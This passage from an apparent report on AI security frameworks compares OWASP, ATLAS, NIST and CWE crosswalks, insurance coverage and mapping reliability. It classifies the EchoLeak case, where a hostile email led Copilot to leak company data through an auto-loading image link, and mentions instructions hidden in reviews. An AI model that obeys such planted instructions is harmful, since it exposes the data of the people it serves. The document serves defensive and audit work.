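Some testing tools now report their results in the frameworks' terms. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that automatically tags each finding with codes from OWASP's two lists, ATLAS and the AI RMF, and calls the result "compliance-ready evidence". The tool uses six of the ten entries in OWASP's 2025 LLM list. It gives supply chain compromise the wrong ATLAS code, AML.T0049 instead of AML.T0010. People can correct the tool's judgement of a finding's severity or whether an attack fully succeeded, and they should also check the codes, since a customer may copy them straight into an audit file.

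Insurers have a financial reason to distinguish between AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a list of 55 threats, which draws on OWASP's and MITRE's catalogues, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each pair, three people judged whether the product covers the threat, excludes it or leaves coverage unclear, or whether the insurer has no public position on it. They worked mainly from public statements, so the results show what insurers advertise, which might not match what they would pay.

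Insurers' categories differ from the frameworks'. Some products name "hallucination" or "AI Model Error", and one standard exclusion removes cover for anything "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Under an ordinary cyber policy, a claim for prompt injection may depend on whether it counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, which an OWASP code does not determine. Leung and colleagues say that underwriters refer to the catalogues, but also see a need for regular contact between the people who write taxonomies and those who sell AI insurance.

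### How people make a crosswalk

A crosswalk matches the entries of one framework to those of another, so a company can reuse work it has already done. Its makers choose a version of each framework, compare the definitions and record how each pair is related. When Shen and colleagues compared their list of threats to MCP with older frameworks, they labeled each threat covered, partly covered or new. They gave new numbers to partly covered threats but had to explain what the older category lacked.

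OWASP included a crosswalk as an appendix to its 2026 LLM list. It maps the ten risks to nine frameworks:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI RMF and its supplement on generative AI
- OWASP's agentic list, its list of data security risks and its scoring system, AIVSS
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

Invicti notes that the appendix replaces links scattered through the entries of the 2025 edition and lists the version of each framework it uses. That makes the mappings easier to check, but someone still has to update them when a framework changes.

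OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a separate and much larger resource, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 combinations to maintain. It appears to have grown out of a project that Guilherme Junior described in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*. In April, that project covered 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, and it linked some OWASP entries to tests that a team could run with tools such as garak. Engineers may find these links more useful than another table of controls, because running a test produces a result.

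Third parties also make many crosswalks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings to the AI RMF that users have submitted. NIST requires these mappings to represent the AI RMF accurately, but a listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

### EchoLeak in four frameworks

EchoLeak, the attack in which a hostile email led Microsoft's Copilot to disclose company data, can be classified in several ways. Microsoft chose CWE-74, and the other classifications below follow from the frameworks' definitions.

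| Framework | Coding | What the coding loses |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | LLM01, Prompt Injection, and LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | The order of events; a count by entry also records one incident twice |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection, followed by AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering, since an image link in Copilot's reply loaded automatically and carried the data out | The flaw that Microsoft had to repair, and the seriousness of the loss |
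| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | NISTAML.015 under NISTAML.03, indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | Copilot's use of the employee's permissions, and the route by which the data left |
| CWE | CWE-74, a general entry for injection; CWE-1427 is a closer match | The harm and, under CWE-74, the role of the language model |

Putting all the codes in one record helps people find the case, but even together, the codes omit details such as whether the employee had to click on anything, which affects the severity score, and whether an insurer would call the email unauthorised access. An incident report should therefore describe the events in plain words first and then add the codes.

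### Why mappings fail

Entries rarely match one to one. In a crosswalk on NIST's site, a single AI RMF outcome about keeping an inventory of AI systems corresponds to five entries in ISO/IEC 42001, covering data, tools, computing resources, staff and documentation. A company that had listed only its data would have a match on paper and an incomplete inventory. (The crosswalk also uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 instead of the published standard.)

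Using a mapping table in reverse can cause worse errors. Singh and colleagues link five CWE entries to OWASP's Prompt Injection, including CWE-89 (SQL injection). The link is reasonable, but a program that used their table to convert CWE codes into OWASP codes would label every ordinary SQL injection as prompt injection, even on a website with no AI. They also list CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information) under two OWASP risks, so the CWE code alone would not determine which one applied.

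Frameworks also differ in what they describe. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) says OWASP's list does not aim to classify attackers' tactics and techniques in detail, and Chang and colleagues note that ATLAS does not prescribe controls. Hiding an instruction in a kettle review is a technique, the possible loss of customers' addresses is a risk, and restricting the email tool is a control. A crosswalk may use the word "maps" for every link between these three, even though the technique can cause the loss and the control only makes it less likely.

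Approximate matches add to the confusion when readers chain them together. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) matches its own categories to "best-fit" ones from OWASP and ATLAS. It lists its category "attention hijacking" in the same row as OWASP's Prompt Injection and ATLAS's LLM Jailbreak. A reader could conclude that the last two are equivalent, but ATLAS has a separate technique for prompt injection.

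OWASP reuses its numbers for different risks, which causes simpler mistakes. LLM03 was Supply Chain in 2025 and Excessive Agency in 2026, so a company that plotted its LLM03 findings for both years would be comparing different risks. A Cyber Security News article about the 2026 edition mistakenly listed Unbounded Consumption under its 2025 number, LLM10.

### How often people agree on mappings

Two sources measured how reliable mappings are, though both concern ordinary security and not AI.

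In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) matched ATT&CK techniques to tasks that protect software supply chains. They used four methods: following chains of published crosswalks, asking a language model, working through ATT&CK's own mitigations, and reading 106 reports on three major attacks. Together the methods produced 4,458 different matches. Agreement between them was 0.1 out of a possible 1, little better than chance. The researchers kept the 251 matches (about 6%) that at least three methods produced.

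The choice of method therefore largely determines what appears in the finished table. The other 94% were not necessarily wrong, because the methods drew on different evidence, and a report on one attack cannot cover every task that might help against a technique.

People agreed much better when they had a shortlist. For an update in August 2026, two researchers separately judged 437 candidate matches and disagreed on only 26, for an agreement score of 0.85. But Hamer and colleagues had already narrowed the list to pairs supported by the attack reports and at least one other method. The score shows that two people can apply the same definitions consistently to a prepared list, but people who start with two whole frameworks may agree less.

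In *What We Found Re-Judging 23,000 Control Mappings*, The Art of Service, a company that sells crosswalks, reports rejecting 12,944 (56%) of the 23,003 automated mappings it checked in its own crosswalks. For each mapping, it asked whether evidence for one control would satisfy an assessor checking the other. Most of the rejected mappings linked controls that only shared a subject. For example, a German cloud criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data" had been matched to controls that restrict access, but it requires the provider to tell customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data.

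These mappings came from one automated process that the company already distrusted, so 56% is not an error rate for crosswalks in general. The company's question is still the right one for any team that wants to reuse its audit evidence. The Art of Service also found that coverage depends on the direction of the mapping. Mapping the EU's data protection law into SP 800-53 gave 4.3% coverage, while the reverse mapping gave 35%, so a single percentage for two frameworks can badly mislead a buyer.

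### Are there too many frameworks?

Critics who think there are too many frameworks can point to OWASP alone, whose crosswalk now draws on four of its own lists. The usual defence is that the frameworks do different jobs. For example, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says red teams can use OWASP's list to decide what to attack and NIST's framework to run and document the work. It suggests turning each OWASP risk into a set of tests, with starting prompts, ways to reword them, a definition of failure and steps for repair.

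This is a good answer when the jobs differ. The kettle shop could use OWASP's list to design its refund assistant and SP 800-53 to find suitable controls, and neither document would replace the other. But that answer doesn't explain why a hostile MCP tool needs separate entries in OWASP's agentic list, Microsoft's failure modes, Cisco's framework and the taxonomy by Shen and colleagues. Those schemes overlap heavily, and each adds work for the people who maintain crosswalks. A small team would lose little by choosing one list of threats and one catalogue of controls, and using a crosswalk only when a customer or auditor asks for another.

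### Does adoption reduce incidents?

None of these surveys, audit rules or mapping studies shows that organisations suffer fewer incidents after they adopt a framework. Maiorano's experiment tested only individual controls, namely filters and usage limits, on small programs.

A simple comparison between adopters and other firms could overstate or understate how much the frameworks help. Adopters probably have more security staff, who would prevent some attacks with or without a framework. They may also keep better logs and so notice attacks that other firms miss, which would make their record look worse.

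A fairer study would recruit similar companies, help a randomly chosen half adopt a framework, and have the same testers attack both groups' applications a year later with methods neither group had seen. Insurers could help pay for it, because they would learn whether adopters deserve lower premiums.
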